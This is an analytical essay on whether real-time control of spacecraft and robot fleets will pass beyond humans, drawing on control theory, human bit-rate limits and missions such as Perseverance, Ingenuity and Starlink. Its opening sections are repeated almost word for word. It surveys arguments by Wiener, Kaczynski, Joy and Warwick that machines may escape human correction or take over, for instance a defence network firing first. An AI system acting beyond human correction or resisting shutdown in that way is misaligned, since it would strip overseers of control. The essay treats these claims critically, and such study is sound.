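# Will real-time control of spacecraft and robot fleets pass beyond human beings, and must people then adapt to the machines?

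## What exactly is claimed, and who has argued it?

Real-time control means making each correction to a moving system before it drifts beyond recovery, as a cyclist does to stay upright or an autopilot does to hold an aircraft level. Since at least the 1960s, writers on automation have argued that some systems will need corrections that people cannot make, so control will pass to machines. Some have added that people will then have to adapt to the machines.

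A lander descending to Mars is the plainest case. It enters the atmosphere at several kilometres a second and must come to rest on the ground within a few minutes. A radio signal takes between about three and twenty-two minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. On many arrival dates, the lander has already landed or crashed by the time flight controllers learn that the descent has begun. They cannot steer it from Earth, so an onboard computer does.

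The number of robots in a fleet can also be a difficulty. Suppose a thousand robots carry shelves around a warehouse at walking pace or slower, and their operator (the person who steers or supervises a machine) is no farther away than the next room. Giving each robot ten seconds of attention would take the operator nearly three hours. So software plans the routes and decides which robot gives way at a crossing, and the operator deals with breakdowns.

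### The argument in five steps

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Some tasks exceed human capacity.
2. People will give those tasks to machines.
3. Whoever makes the decisions in a task holds control of it.
4. So people lose control of those tasks.
5. People without control must adapt to the machines that have it.

The first step in the argument is that some tasks exceed human capacity, which is a question of fact that measurement can do much to settle. The second is a forecast that people will hand such tasks over, which could come true because machines do the work better or because competition and dependence leave people little choice. The third is a claim about what the word "control" means, and I think the argument depends mostly on this step.

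## What exactly is claimed, and who has argued it?

Real-time control means correcting a moving system quickly enough to keep it from drifting beyond recovery. A cyclist does it to stay upright, and an autopilot does it to hold an aircraft level. Since at least the 1960s, writers on automation have argued that some systems will need corrections that people cannot make, so control will pass from people to machines. Some have added that people will then have to adapt to the machines.

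A lander descending to Mars is the clearest case. It enters the atmosphere at several kilometres a second and has to be at rest on the ground a few minutes later. A radio signal takes between about three and twenty-two minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, depending on the planets' positions. On many arrival dates, the lander has therefore already landed or crashed when flight controllers learn that the descent has begun. An onboard computer steers the lander because the controllers cannot do so from Earth.

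The number of robots in a fleet raises a different difficulty. Suppose a thousand robots carry shelves around a warehouse, no faster than a person walks and no farther away than the next room. If an operator (the person who steers or supervises a machine) gave each robot ten seconds of attention, one round of the fleet would take nearly three hours. So software plans the routes and determines which robot gives way at a crossing, and the operator deals with breakdowns.

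### The argument in five steps

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Some tasks exceed human capacity.
2. People will give those tasks to machines.
3. Whoever makes the decisions in a task holds control of it.
4. So people lose control of those tasks.
5. People without control must adapt to the machines that have it.

Whether a task exceeds human capacity is a question of fact, and measurement can settle much of it. The claim that people will hand such tasks over is a forecast, which could come true because machines do the work better or because competition and dependence leave people little choice. The third step is a claim about what the word "control" means, and the argument depends mostly on it. Anyone who rejects it can hold that a person keeps control of a task even when a machine makes nearly every decision.

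Even if we grant the first three steps, the fourth shows only that people lose control of particular tasks. A space agency that cannot steer a lander's descent still chose the landing site, and could have decided not to launch. The larger conclusion, that people lose control of their affairs in general, follows only if these tasks multiply until they include almost everything important.

The last step also has a gap, because people do not always have to adapt to what they do not control. They adapt to the weather, but engineers built the lift to suit passengers, who do not control its motor. Abbink (2014) taught engineering students the opposite of step 5 in *Human Controller*, a course at Delft University of Technology: "Adapt the device to the human, not the human to the device!"

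### Four ways to exceed human capacity

The first premise can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

A task may be too fast for a person to control because the system changes before they can see what is happening, decide and move. The test is to compare the time available with human reaction times. A task may also be too distant, so that signals arrive too late even when the person reacts quickly enough. The test is then how long the machine can safely run without a correction. Or a task may involve too many machines, even if each is easy to direct alone. In that case, the test is how many machines one operator can keep doing useful work.

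Or the task may be too complex for people to work out the right decision, even with time to spare. This claim is the hardest of the four to test, because it requires showing that people still fail when they divide the work among specialists and use the best instruments they have. It is easy to show that one unaided person fails to understand a system, but this proves little.

The remedies differ as well. Putting a crew on board removes the distance, and hiring more operators deals with the number of machines, at a price, but neither makes anybody's reactions faster. Evidence for one meaning therefore doesn't support another. The Mars lander shows the effect of distance, and partly of speed, and the warehouse shows the effect of number, but neither shows that any decision is too complex for people to make. An argument that starts from landers and ends with a civilisation that nobody understands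 has changed the meaning of its first premise.

### What "control" covers

A control loop is a repeated cycle of measuring, deciding and correcting. For example, a driver trying to hold a steady speed sees the speedometer needle fall on a hill, presses the accelerator and looks again. Teleoperation means steering a distant machine movement by movement, as the driver would do if they sat in an office and worked the car's wheel and pedals by radio while watching a video picture.

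With cruise control, the driver picks a speed and a small computer holds it by adjusting the throttle many times a second. The driver watches the road and brakes if something looks wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. A person sets goals and limits, watches the result and steps in when needed, while the machine runs the fast control loop.

The car might also overtake on its own. If it waits for the driver to approve each manoeuvre, the driver is "in the loop". If it overtakes without asking while the driver watches and can stop it, the driver is "on the loop". If the driver is asleep on the back seat, the driver is "out of the loop".

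A robot usually has several control loops stacked on one another. *A Robotics Perspective on Human Spaceflight* describes a hierarchy of three layers. The lowest, which includes teleoperation, responds within milliseconds to about a tenth of a second. The middle layer handles path control and obstacle avoidance. The highest works out plans, with feedback over minutes or hours. A person far too slow for the bottom layer may have ample time at the top, so who makes the decisions can differ from layer to layer.

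The third step is plausible for goals and for the power to stop, but much less so for throttle settings. A driver who switches on cruise control gives up many throttle decisions but still chooses the speed, and few people would say that she has lost control of the car. Nearly everyone would say so if the software also set the destination and did not respond to the brake pedal.

Advocates of handing control to machines have not always distinguished a person above the loop, who still directs the machine, from a person out of the loop, who does not. *Let's Get Out*, an undated slide from the Computing Research Association, cites a shortage of time and people and urges engineers to "Get The Human Out / Above The Loop".

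### Too fast to judge

Before computers existed, the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines might take over the control of mankind. The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought that people had dismissed Butler too easily. Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what its maker put into it and must therefore stay open to human correction.

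Wiener's evidence was an IBM program that played checkers. It scored each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as the number of pieces gained and their freedom to move, then chose the move with the highest score. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed its past games and changed the weights to fit the games that had ended in wins. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such machines escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers. He had warned of this in 1949, in a passage that Vice later reprinted, calling every degree of independence that people give a learning machine "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes".

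The checkers example is weak on its own, because a programmer who loses a game to a machine still controls it and can switch it off. Wiener's better argument is that even if people can eventually understand any machine, it may finish its task long before they do. He compared this to a driver whose car has already hit the wall by the time the driver senses the danger.

He also compared people with an off switch to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot feel where their limbs are. The switch may work, but people may not know when to use it until it is too late.

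One of Wiener's examples unfolds over months. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The danger depends on how long people need to notice the harm compared with how long the machine needs to do it. Wiener's problem is therefore broader than reaction times, and also easier to treat, since better information helps people notice the harm sooner.

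Wiener's own remedy was to choose the purpose with more care. If people start a machine that they cannot usefully interrupt, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". So Wiener accepted that people may be unable to correct a machine while it acts, but thought they could still exercise control beforehand. He did not think this easy, and warned that a machine that had learned from war games with badly chosen rules for victory might win on points at the cost of national survival.

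Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, answered in *Science* a few months later. *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, on Today in Science History, quotes his reply that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it has no will, and that its only intentions are its programmer's or ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

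The reply is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to rebel, but a weak one to the example of the bottle factory, which ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked. It also bears on the third step, because if a machine's decisions only carry out its programmer's instructions, the programmer may be the one who "makes the decisions". The two men disagreed about how far that holds for a machine that has changed its own weights.

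In 1964, Wiener still thought people could keep machines under control if they treated them as a way to extend their own powers. He blamed the danger on "intellectual laziness" in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report. The interviewer also asked whether man was changing his environment beyond his capacity to adjust to it. Wiener called that "the $64 question" and said only that we would know soon enough, or would not be here to know.

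### Too complex to decide, too useful to switch off

The best-known statement of the complexity argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed three people and wounded many others in a seventeen-year bombing campaign. Newspapers published his manifesto under duress. In the text printed in The Washington Post (1995), he supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. He argues that people would then either let the machines make all their own decisions or keep control over them.

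Kaczynski suggested that human beings might drift into dependence on machines, without handing over power on purpose or having machines seize it. As society becomes more complex and machines more intelligent, people let machines make more and more of their decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running may be so complex that people are "incapable of making them intelligently". The machines would then be in effective control, and people would depend on them so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

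In Kaczynski's account, unlike in the five steps, people first hand over decisions that they could still make themselves and only later become unable to make them, perhaps because of the handover. If that is right, measuring what people can do today will not settle the question. But Kaczynski says only that these things "might" or "may" happen, and he cites no system that has gone through the whole sequence.

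He gave equal space to the possibility that people keep control. In that case, he argued, control over large systems will belong to "a tiny elite", with everyone else superfluous. The fourth step is therefore ambiguous, because "people lose control" can be true of almost everybody while a few keep a great deal of it.

Kaczynski also comes nearest to the claim that people must adapt. He wrote that technology is creating an environment to which natural selection has not adapted human beings, so either people will be artificially re-engineered or natural selection will adapt them slowly and painfully. He thought re-engineering far more likely. He expected pressure to engineer people even if artificial intelligence failed, so in his version adaptation follows from living in a technological society and doesn't depend on handing control to machines.

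Most readers know the passage through Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who met it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, reprinted it, called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane", and admitted he saw "some merit in the reasoning". Joy worried less about the loss of human control than about technology that copies itself destructively. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) identified the latter as his main concern when the essay appeared, and said sensationalists had pounced on the extract.

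Neither Kaczynski nor Joy thought people had to submit. Kaczynski wanted a revolution to destroy industrial society. Joy wanted "relinquishment", an agreement to limit the development of the most dangerous technologies, and he believed there was still time. In Joy's essay, his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, does accept adaptation. When Joy asked him about Kurzweil's idea that humans would merge with robots, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that we would get used to them.

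Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was gloomier than any of them. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) argued that people hold first place on Earth only because of their intelligence, and that machines will become more intelligent than they are. He imagined a defence network that responds to an attack without human action. If it were intelligent enough, it might decide to fire first, particularly against an enemy with a similar network.

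He answered the objection that people can always switch a machine off. A country that switched off its defences would be open to attack, he argued, and nobody could switch off the Internet because it is too big and people depend on it too much. He predicted that as people gave it more intelligence they would "ultimately lose control altogether", and said they should be ready for "a life of slavery".

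The Internet example concerns the harm that shutting it down would cause, not human slowness or decisions too hard for people to make. But stopping a system is only one way to control it. A city cannot do without its water supply, yet engineers repair and reroute it all the time. Warwick's argument that dependence leads to slavery also requires machines whose aims conflict with human aims, and greater intelligence alone does not give them such aims. He and Wiener both thought that people might be unable to stop a machine in time. Wiener wanted people to take more care over what they ask machines to do, while Warwick expected a takeover and advised his readers to enjoy their dominance while it lasted.

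### The version with spacecraft and robots

No one is known to have made the full argument about spacecraft and robot fleets. The closest proposal is *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control* (Brooks and Flynn, 1989), which urged space agencies to explore the solar system with large numbers of mass-produced, simple, autonomous robots weighing one or two kilograms each. The two MIT researchers began with cost, arguing that long planning makes a mission expensive, and that the more expensive the mission, the more catastrophic its failure. In their proposal, designers choose to make the robots autonomous.

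In *Out of Control*, the writer Kevin Kelly generalized a similar idea. He argued that to benefit from machines that behave like living things, people must give them guidelines and self-governance, and "relinquish some of our total control". He wanted complex machines to be more biological because people could not manage them otherwise. On that view, people give up control of the details to keep some control of the whole.

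## How fast, and how much, can a person control?

A person steering a machine makes each correction after a short delay and can put only a limited amount of information into corrections each second. Distance lengthens the delay, and a larger fleet needs more information. These limits help show when a task is too fast or too distant for people, or involves too many machines, but they have little bearing on whether it is too complex.

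### Late corrections

A parked rover stays where it is when nobody touches it, so a late correction does little harm. A robot that balances on two wheels is harder to look after. Once it leans it starts to fall, and the farther it leans the faster it falls. In the simplest description, the lean x grows in proportion to itself:

dx/dt = λx

The lean doubles every 0.69/λ seconds, where λ (lambda) is the rate of divergence. If λ is 3 per second, the lean doubles about every 0.23 seconds.

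To keep the robot up, the operator pushes back in proportion to the lean they see. Engineers call this proportional feedback. But what the operator sees is out of date by some delay τ (tau), so the equation becomes:

dx/dt = λx(t) − kx(t − τ)

Here k is the strength of the push. If k is smaller than λ, the push is too weak to stop the fall. If k is much larger, the operator responds to a lean that is already gone and keeps pushing after the robot is upright. The robot then tips the other way, the next push is bigger, and the swings grow until it falls over.

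So k has a lower limit, which is λ, and an upper limit, which depends on the delay. At the upper limit the robot swings back and forth for ever, and the swings neither grow nor shrink. Putting a steady swing of frequency ω into the equation gives two conditions, λ = k cos ωτ and ω = k sin ωτ. Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives:

tan(ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(λτ)

The left side is greater than 1 for any angle ωτ between zero and a quarter turn, so the equation has a solution in that range only if λτ is less than 1. As λτ rises towards 1, the upper limit on k falls to meet the lower limit, and beyond that point no strength of push will keep the robot up.

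Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, list a rate of about 5 bits per second for choice-reaction experiments, in which people pick the right response to a signal. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a person takes about 0.2 seconds to answer each one. That is a reasonable round figure for the delay in a quick human reaction, and a harder choice takes longer.

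With a delay of 0.2 seconds and λ = 3, the operator can use any k between 3 and about 6. That range narrows to between 4.5 and about 5.3 at λ = 4.5, which leaves little room for error, and disappears at λ = 5.

Radio links make the limit much stricter. *A Robotics Perspective on Human Spaceflight* gives a delay of 1.5 seconds or more for a robot in geostationary orbit, including delays from signal processing and computer networks, and a round trip of 2.6 seconds for the Moon. The table applies the same rule to these delays and to a six-minute round trip, about the shortest for Mars. The figures for radio links exclude the operator's reaction time.

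| Delay | Where it arises | λ must stay below (per second) | Error doubles no faster than every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | Operator beside the robot | 5 | 0.14 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | Geostationary orbit | 0.67 | 1 second |
| 2.6 seconds | The Moon | 0.38 | 1.8 seconds |
| 6 minutes | Mars at its closest | 0.003 | 4 minutes |

If a machine is stable, operators can work around long delays by commanding a small movement, waiting to see the result and then commanding another. *A Robotics Perspective on Human Spaceflight* describes this "move-and-wait" method as necessary beyond a delay of about one second. The method is slow and can't be used on a robot that is falling over, but it works for a stationary robot arm because little happens to the arm while the operator waits.

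The rule that λτ must be less than 1 applies only to proportional feedback. An operator who also responds to how quickly the lean is changing can, in theory, balance a robot with λτ up to nearly 2. A controller with a good model of the robot can do better still, by calculating where the robot is now from the old measurement and the effect of every push since then.

Prediction removes the sharp cut-off, but small errors in the prediction still grow while the controller waits for new measurements. *Exploiting timing information in event-triggered stabilization of linear systems with disturbances* (Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and colleagues, 2018) shows that an error can grow by a factor of e^(λτ) during the delay, and that disturbances add to it. Here τ is the delay in seconds and λ is the rate at which the error grows. For a robot with λ = 3 and an operator 0.2 seconds behind, the factor is about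 1.8, which is tolerable. With a six-minute delay, the factor for the same robot has 470 digits. No sensor is accurate enough to make that prediction useful, so a person on Earth will never be able to balance a robot on Mars by hand.

### Ten bits a second

Even an operator who reacts quickly enough may have too many corrections to make. Zheng and Meister, two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, estimated how much information people's actions contain. They asked how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task.

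"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" uses as its main example a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or about ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. Each keystroke would carry several bits if the typist chose at random among the keyboard's dozens of keys. Pressing a key harder than usual adds no information because the text comes out the same.

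Slow fingers don't seem to explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder memorised a cube in about 5.5 seconds, before making any move of the solution. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so his rate was 11.8 bits per second. Zheng and Meister also give about 10 bits per second for a professional player of the strategy game StarCraft, 7 for a strong Tetris player and 10 to 12 for the best performance in laboratory tests of movement.

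"About 10" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, though. The same list runs from 5 bits per second for choice reactions and memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) gives a lower figure of 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control, which selects what gets a person's attention. The researchers varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them, then estimated the capacity from the accuracy of the answers.

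The main objection is that Zheng and Meister omitted the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including these signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

It is hard to say how much higher. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, calculated that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, if each of 14 joint groups can be in any of ten positions and someone records them ten times a second. This calculation treats every position as equally likely, regardless of where the joint was before or where the other joints are. But a knee that was straight a tenth of a second ago is probably still nearly straight, and the positions of the hip and ankle remove much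 of the remaining uncertainty. The true figure for posture at that resolution must be well below 465, although including finer movements would raise it.

Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, report a result that is harder to reconcile with a fixed limit. They had people follow a moving target, a task much closer to steering than typing is. They separated the part of the movement that people could predict from the part that corrected errors, and found that the information in the corrections rose as the task got harder. People may therefore have spare capacity that easy tasks do not reveal.

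These objections matter for someone steering one machine. A practised cyclist balances without thinking, using the same unconscious control that keeps a person upright on foot. But each person has only one body, and so can control only one machine this way at a time. Zheng and Meister note that the senses process thousands of things in parallel, while deliberate thought handles one at a time, so a person with two competing tasks has to delay the second. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between senses and behaviour would be less striking if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel at 10 bits per second each. An operator steering a thousand robots would need a similar ability, which people don't have.

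### How many balancing robots fit into ten bits

The data-rate theorem, a result in control theory, gives the minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to keep an unstable system under control. Suppose a controller knows only that a robot's lean is within a certain range. Without new information, that range doubles in the time an uncorrected lean would take to double. One bit can identify which half of the range contains the lean, which cuts the range back to its former size. The controller therefore needs at least one bit for every doubling.

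An error that grows at rate λ doubles λ/ln 2 times a second, where ln 2 is about 0.69, so controlling it takes at least λ/ln 2 bits per second. With λ = 3, the minimum is about 4.3 bits per second. The range of possible errors then grows about twentyfold each second, so four bits are too few because they distinguish only 16 parts of that range, while five are more than enough, at 32.

*Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) recounts how the theorem grew from this simple case. Tatikonda and Mitter extended it to systems with many variables and bounded disturbances, where the minimum data rate is the sum over all the unstable parts. Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, found that the same condition applies to random disturbances, even unbounded ones, provided that "stable" means keeping the average squared error finite.

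The theorem applies directly to a fleet because the robots' requirements add up. If an operator can supply 10 bits per second and each robot needs 4.3, the operator can control two. A thousand robots need about 4,300 bits per second, and therefore five hundred operators with two robots each. At 50 bits per second, the highest figure on Zheng and Meister's list, one person could control eleven.

Even two robots is an optimistic estimate. With λ = 3, a proportional correction has to arrive within a third of a second. The operator takes 0.2 seconds to react, so each robot can wait only another 0.13 seconds while the operator attends to the other one.

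A laboratory test of the theorem suggests how little it takes to use up a person's capacity. Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti (2019), in *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels*, used two small propellers to balance an upright sheet of plywood 18 centimetres long. The system's unstable part had λ = 7.32, which requires 10.56 bits per second. That is slightly more than Zheng and Meister's estimate for a whole person, and λ is also too high for proportional feedback with a human delay. A cheap Raspberry Pi computer, taking measurements every three thousandths of a second, kept the sheet upright in most runs.

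The sensor in that experiment sent a message only when the error reached a threshold, so the controller got information from when a message arrived as well as from its contents. With delays of up to 0.006 seconds, the contents carried only 8.66 bits per second, less than the theoretical minimum, and the timing supplied the rest. When the delay could be as long as 0.015 seconds, the timing conveyed less, and each message needed seven bits instead of one. An operator who receives messages later therefore also needs more information in each one.

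The theorem describes an ideal controller, and most of its assumptions make the operator's task look easier than it is. It assumes that the machine follows a simple linear equation, that the controller has the exact value of λ, and that no bits are wasted. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) derives further limits for cases where the machine's behaviour is uncertain. Human operators usually face this uncertainty, and nothing in Zheng and Meister's measurements suggests that people encode their corrections in the most efficient way.

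The theorem also gives only the information rate needed to keep the error from growing without limit, even if the error stays large. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, calculated the rate needed for a given precision in noisy systems. Information must flow at least as fast as uncertainty about the system would grow at the instant control stopped. For a balancing robot that gets random knocks, this minimum is λ/ln 2 plus an extra amount that quadruples each time the operator halves the permitted wobble. If the extra amount starts at 4.3 bits per second, one robot needs 8.7 in total, and halving the wobble raises the total to nearly 22.

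The same calculation shows that stable machines can also use up an operator's attention. Under the data-rate theorem, controlling a robot that comes to rest by itself requires no information, but holding it steadier than it would naturally settle does.

### Leaving the balancing to the machine

If each robot has its own sensors and computer and balances itself, the theorem still requires at least 4.3 bits per second to pass from the sensors to the motors, but this happens inside the robot. The operator sends each robot one 20-bit order an hour, which is enough to pick one of about a million possible orders. A thousand robots therefore need 20,000 bits an hour, or about 5.6 bits per second. By this measure, one person can direct a thousand of these robots, even though that person could not have balanced three of them.

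This calculation is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the operator gives an order every 3.6 seconds, all day long, and spends no time finding out what the robots are doing. If the right figure for deliberate choice is the 3 to 4 bits per second that Wu and colleagues found, the operator could control only about 540 to 720 robots. But an order that applies to every robot at once takes 20 bits however large the fleet is, and an order that the robots' software could have predicted takes fewer.

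People already divide up the control of their own bodies in a similar way. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes a skilled Rubik's cube player who may decide only a few times a second which face to turn or which learned sequence to use. Each turn also takes many small adjustments of grip, muscle and joint, which the player leaves to trained movements, the spinal cord and the sense of touch. On Jiang's account, the 10 bits per second cover the choice of goals, and the faster control that Sauerbrei wanted to include carries out those goals. Zheng and Meister suggest that paralysed patients who can speak could similarly direct a powered exoskeleton with a few spoken commands and leave the movements to the machine.

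Some fighter aircraft have worked like this since the 1970s. The designers of the F-16 made it less stable than earlier aircraft so that it could change direction faster. Computers measure its motion and adjust the control surfaces many times a second to keep it from pitching out of control. The pilot uses the stick to command a climb or a turn, and the computers work out how to move the surfaces. The pilot could not keep the aircraft stable if all the computers failed, so the designers fitted several.

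The F-16 is a harder case for the five-step argument than cruise control. A driver can switch cruise control off and work the pedals, but the pilot has handed over a whole layer of decisions and cannot take it back in flight. Yet the pilot still decides where the aircraft goes and what it does there, and hardly anyone would say that people have lost control of the F-16. The limits on speed and information prevent a person from steering such machines directly, but not from directing them more slowly.

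How slowly a person can respond depends on which errors the machine leaves them to correct. A robot that balances perfectly may still be rolling towards the top of a staircase, and if only the operator can notice this, the operator again has to act before it falls. As a rough guide, the delay rule says that an error that may have to wait an hour for the next order should take at least about 42 minutes to double. A warehouse robot that is gradually falling behind with its deliveries probably meets that condition, but one approaching the stairs does not, so it also needs a way to stop itself.

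## Do machines already fly spacecraft, and what is left for people?

Computers already do most of the moment-to-moment flying in space, and on some missions they also plan the route or the day's work. People choose where a mission goes and what it is for, check some of the plans, and step in when the software fails. How much is left to people depends mainly on the mission's distance from Earth and the number of spacecraft.

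### Too far away to steer

A radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, three to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and about 33 to 54 minutes to reach Jupiter. Because signals must travel both ways, a correction from Earth reaches a spacecraft at Jupiter at least 65 minutes after the event that made it necessary.

Stahl (2025), in *Exploration on autopilot*, says a signal takes around an hour to travel to a probe and back on missions to Europa and Enceladus, two icy moons where probes might look for life. That is close to the minimum for Europa, which orbits Jupiter, but the round trip to Enceladus, which orbits Saturn, takes more than two hours.

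When NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, the descent took about seven minutes and a signal took about eleven to reach Earth. So the onboard computer opened the parachute, compared pictures of the ground with a stored map, and picked a safe spot within the area people had chosen.

Perseverance carried a small helicopter, Ingenuity, which made 72 flights between 2021 and 2024. None lasted three minutes, so each flight was over before anyone on Earth could know it had begun. The team sent the route in advance, and the onboard software used pictures of the ground to keep the helicopter steady.

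About a minute into the sixth flight, the system lost one picture, and every later picture carried the wrong time. The software then corrected for errors at the wrong moments, so the helicopter rocked back and forth, much as the balancing robot does when its operator reacts too late. It still landed safely because its designers had left a wide margin for error. Engineers on Earth worked out the cause afterwards.

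Even a much shorter delay can rule out steering from Earth. In 2022 NASA crashed a probe called DART into the asteroid Dimorphos to see whether the impact would change the asteroid's orbit. Its signals took just over half a minute to reach Earth, and it was travelling at about six kilometres per second. People chose the asteroid, but an onboard algorithm commanded the spacecraft by itself for the whole final phase, as Stahl describes.

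### From goals to plans

A landing computer follows a procedure that engineers worked out beforehand, but in May 1999 NASA tested software, called Remote Agent, that could work out its own. It ran on Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. Controllers sent Remote Agent goals, such as photographing asteroids to help with navigation. One part of the software turned the goals into a schedule, another carried it out, and a third looked for faults by comparing the probe's behaviour with a model of its hardware.

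Controllers had rehearsed the test on the ground and watched it in flight, but they did not write the detailed plan. Partway through, the probe's engine failed to shut down on schedule. Parts of the software had locked up waiting for one another, a fault that depended on exact timing and had not appeared in the rehearsals. Remote Agent could look for faults in the probe's hardware, but not for this one in its own software. Engineers stopped the test, found the cause, and ran a shorter test in which the software dealt with several simulated failures.

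Routine use came much later. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, describe an onboard planner that makes scheduling decisions on the spot to save time and energy. A schedule written on Earth has to allow for tasks that overrun, so time is wasted when a task finishes early. According to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026), the planner was delivered in late 2023, more than 24 years after Remote Agent, and has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 per cent. People still supply the tasks that the planner fits into the rover's day.

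Perseverance also does most of its own driving. Its navigation software, AutoNav, builds a three-dimensional map of the ground ahead and searches for a safe route. Clubic's *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* reports that AutoNav considers about 1,700 paths before each manoeuvre, on a computer about as powerful as a home computer of the late 1990s. AutoNav has steered the rover for about 90 per cent of its driving, compared with 6.2 per cent for Curiosity, which landed in 2012.

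In 2023 the Perseverance rover crossed a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak. The straight route was 520 metres, but the rover drove 759 metres to get around rocks that did not appear in the pictures from orbit. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the mission, estimated that the crossing would have taken three times as long if people had planned all of it. By October 2026 Perseverance had driven farther than any other vehicle on another planet, as CBS News reported in *Perseverance Mars rover sets new driving record on surface of another world*.

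The 90 per cent figure describes who steered and gives very little information about who made the important decisions. Pplware's *Perseverance já conduz sozinho e usa IA para procurar vida em Marte* explains that operators still set the goals and destinations and leave the rover to find the path between them.

Software makes some scientific choices too. According to Stahl, every NASA rover on Mars since Opportunity has been able to pick out spots in a wide picture to photograph in detail. SpaceNexus' *The Role of AI in Space Exploration* describes a system on Perseverance, called AEGIS, that also picks rocks for the rover's laser to analyse. *AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix* (Brown, 2026) puts a rover's accuracy in choosing its own laser targets at 93 per cent. The errors matter little because a poor choice wastes a measurement but doesn't damage the rover. The same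 error rate would be unacceptable in software that decided whether a slope was safe to drive on.

### A route planned by a language model

AutoNav uses only what is visible from the rover, so it cannot plan far ahead. For 28 years, human drivers at JPL planned the longer routes by studying the terrain and marking waypoints for rovers to follow, usually no more than 100 metres apart. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance instead followed waypoints drawn up on Earth by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic.

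Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples and to plot a path in ten-metre segments. It revised the waypoints and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language. JPL's engineers then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

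NASA and Anthropic describe the human role differently. NASA announced that the team had created the route "without the input of human route planners". Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* mentions that engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more precisely there.

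NASA also says that Claude had the same imagery as human planners, which is hard to reconcile with the missing pictures. Anthropic's account of the corrections is probably more reliable on this point because it goes against the company's interest in making its product look capable.

Sand can end a mission, as it did when the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. Nobody knows whether Perseverance would have had trouble in the corridor without the drivers' change. Two short drives are too few to show how often such plans would fail if nobody checked them.

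The drives are still useful evidence of why people hand work over to machines. Human drivers could plan these routes and had done so for decades. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimated that using Claude would halve the planning time and let them fit in more drives. Space agencies also have a financial reason to automate. Stahl notes that NASA's science directorate spent $2.4 billion on running its missions during the 2010s, and that a saving of 15 per cent would have paid for another mission like DART. In both cases, people have reason to give machines tasks that do not exceed human capacity, so the second step of the five-step argument can come true without the first.

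### A manoeuvre every 76 seconds

Satellites near Earth are close enough for people to control from the ground, but there are now so many that avoiding collisions takes a great deal of work. The largest fleet is Starlink, which SpaceX uses to provide internet access. In a filing with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, SpaceX (2026) reported that between December 2025 and May 2026 its first-generation satellites made 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres and its second-generation satellites made 142,015. The total is 207,152, or about one every 76 seconds.

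People at SpaceX set the rule for when Starlink satellites move to avoid a collision, and software applies it. A satellite moves automatically if the calculated chance of a collision is greater than 3 in 10 million, whereas the usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000. SpaceX doesn't first agree with the other operator on who should move. When another operator's satellite is passing through Starlink's orbits on its way elsewhere, though, SpaceX often arranges for that operator to act first. Starlink satellites can still move later if the risk remains.

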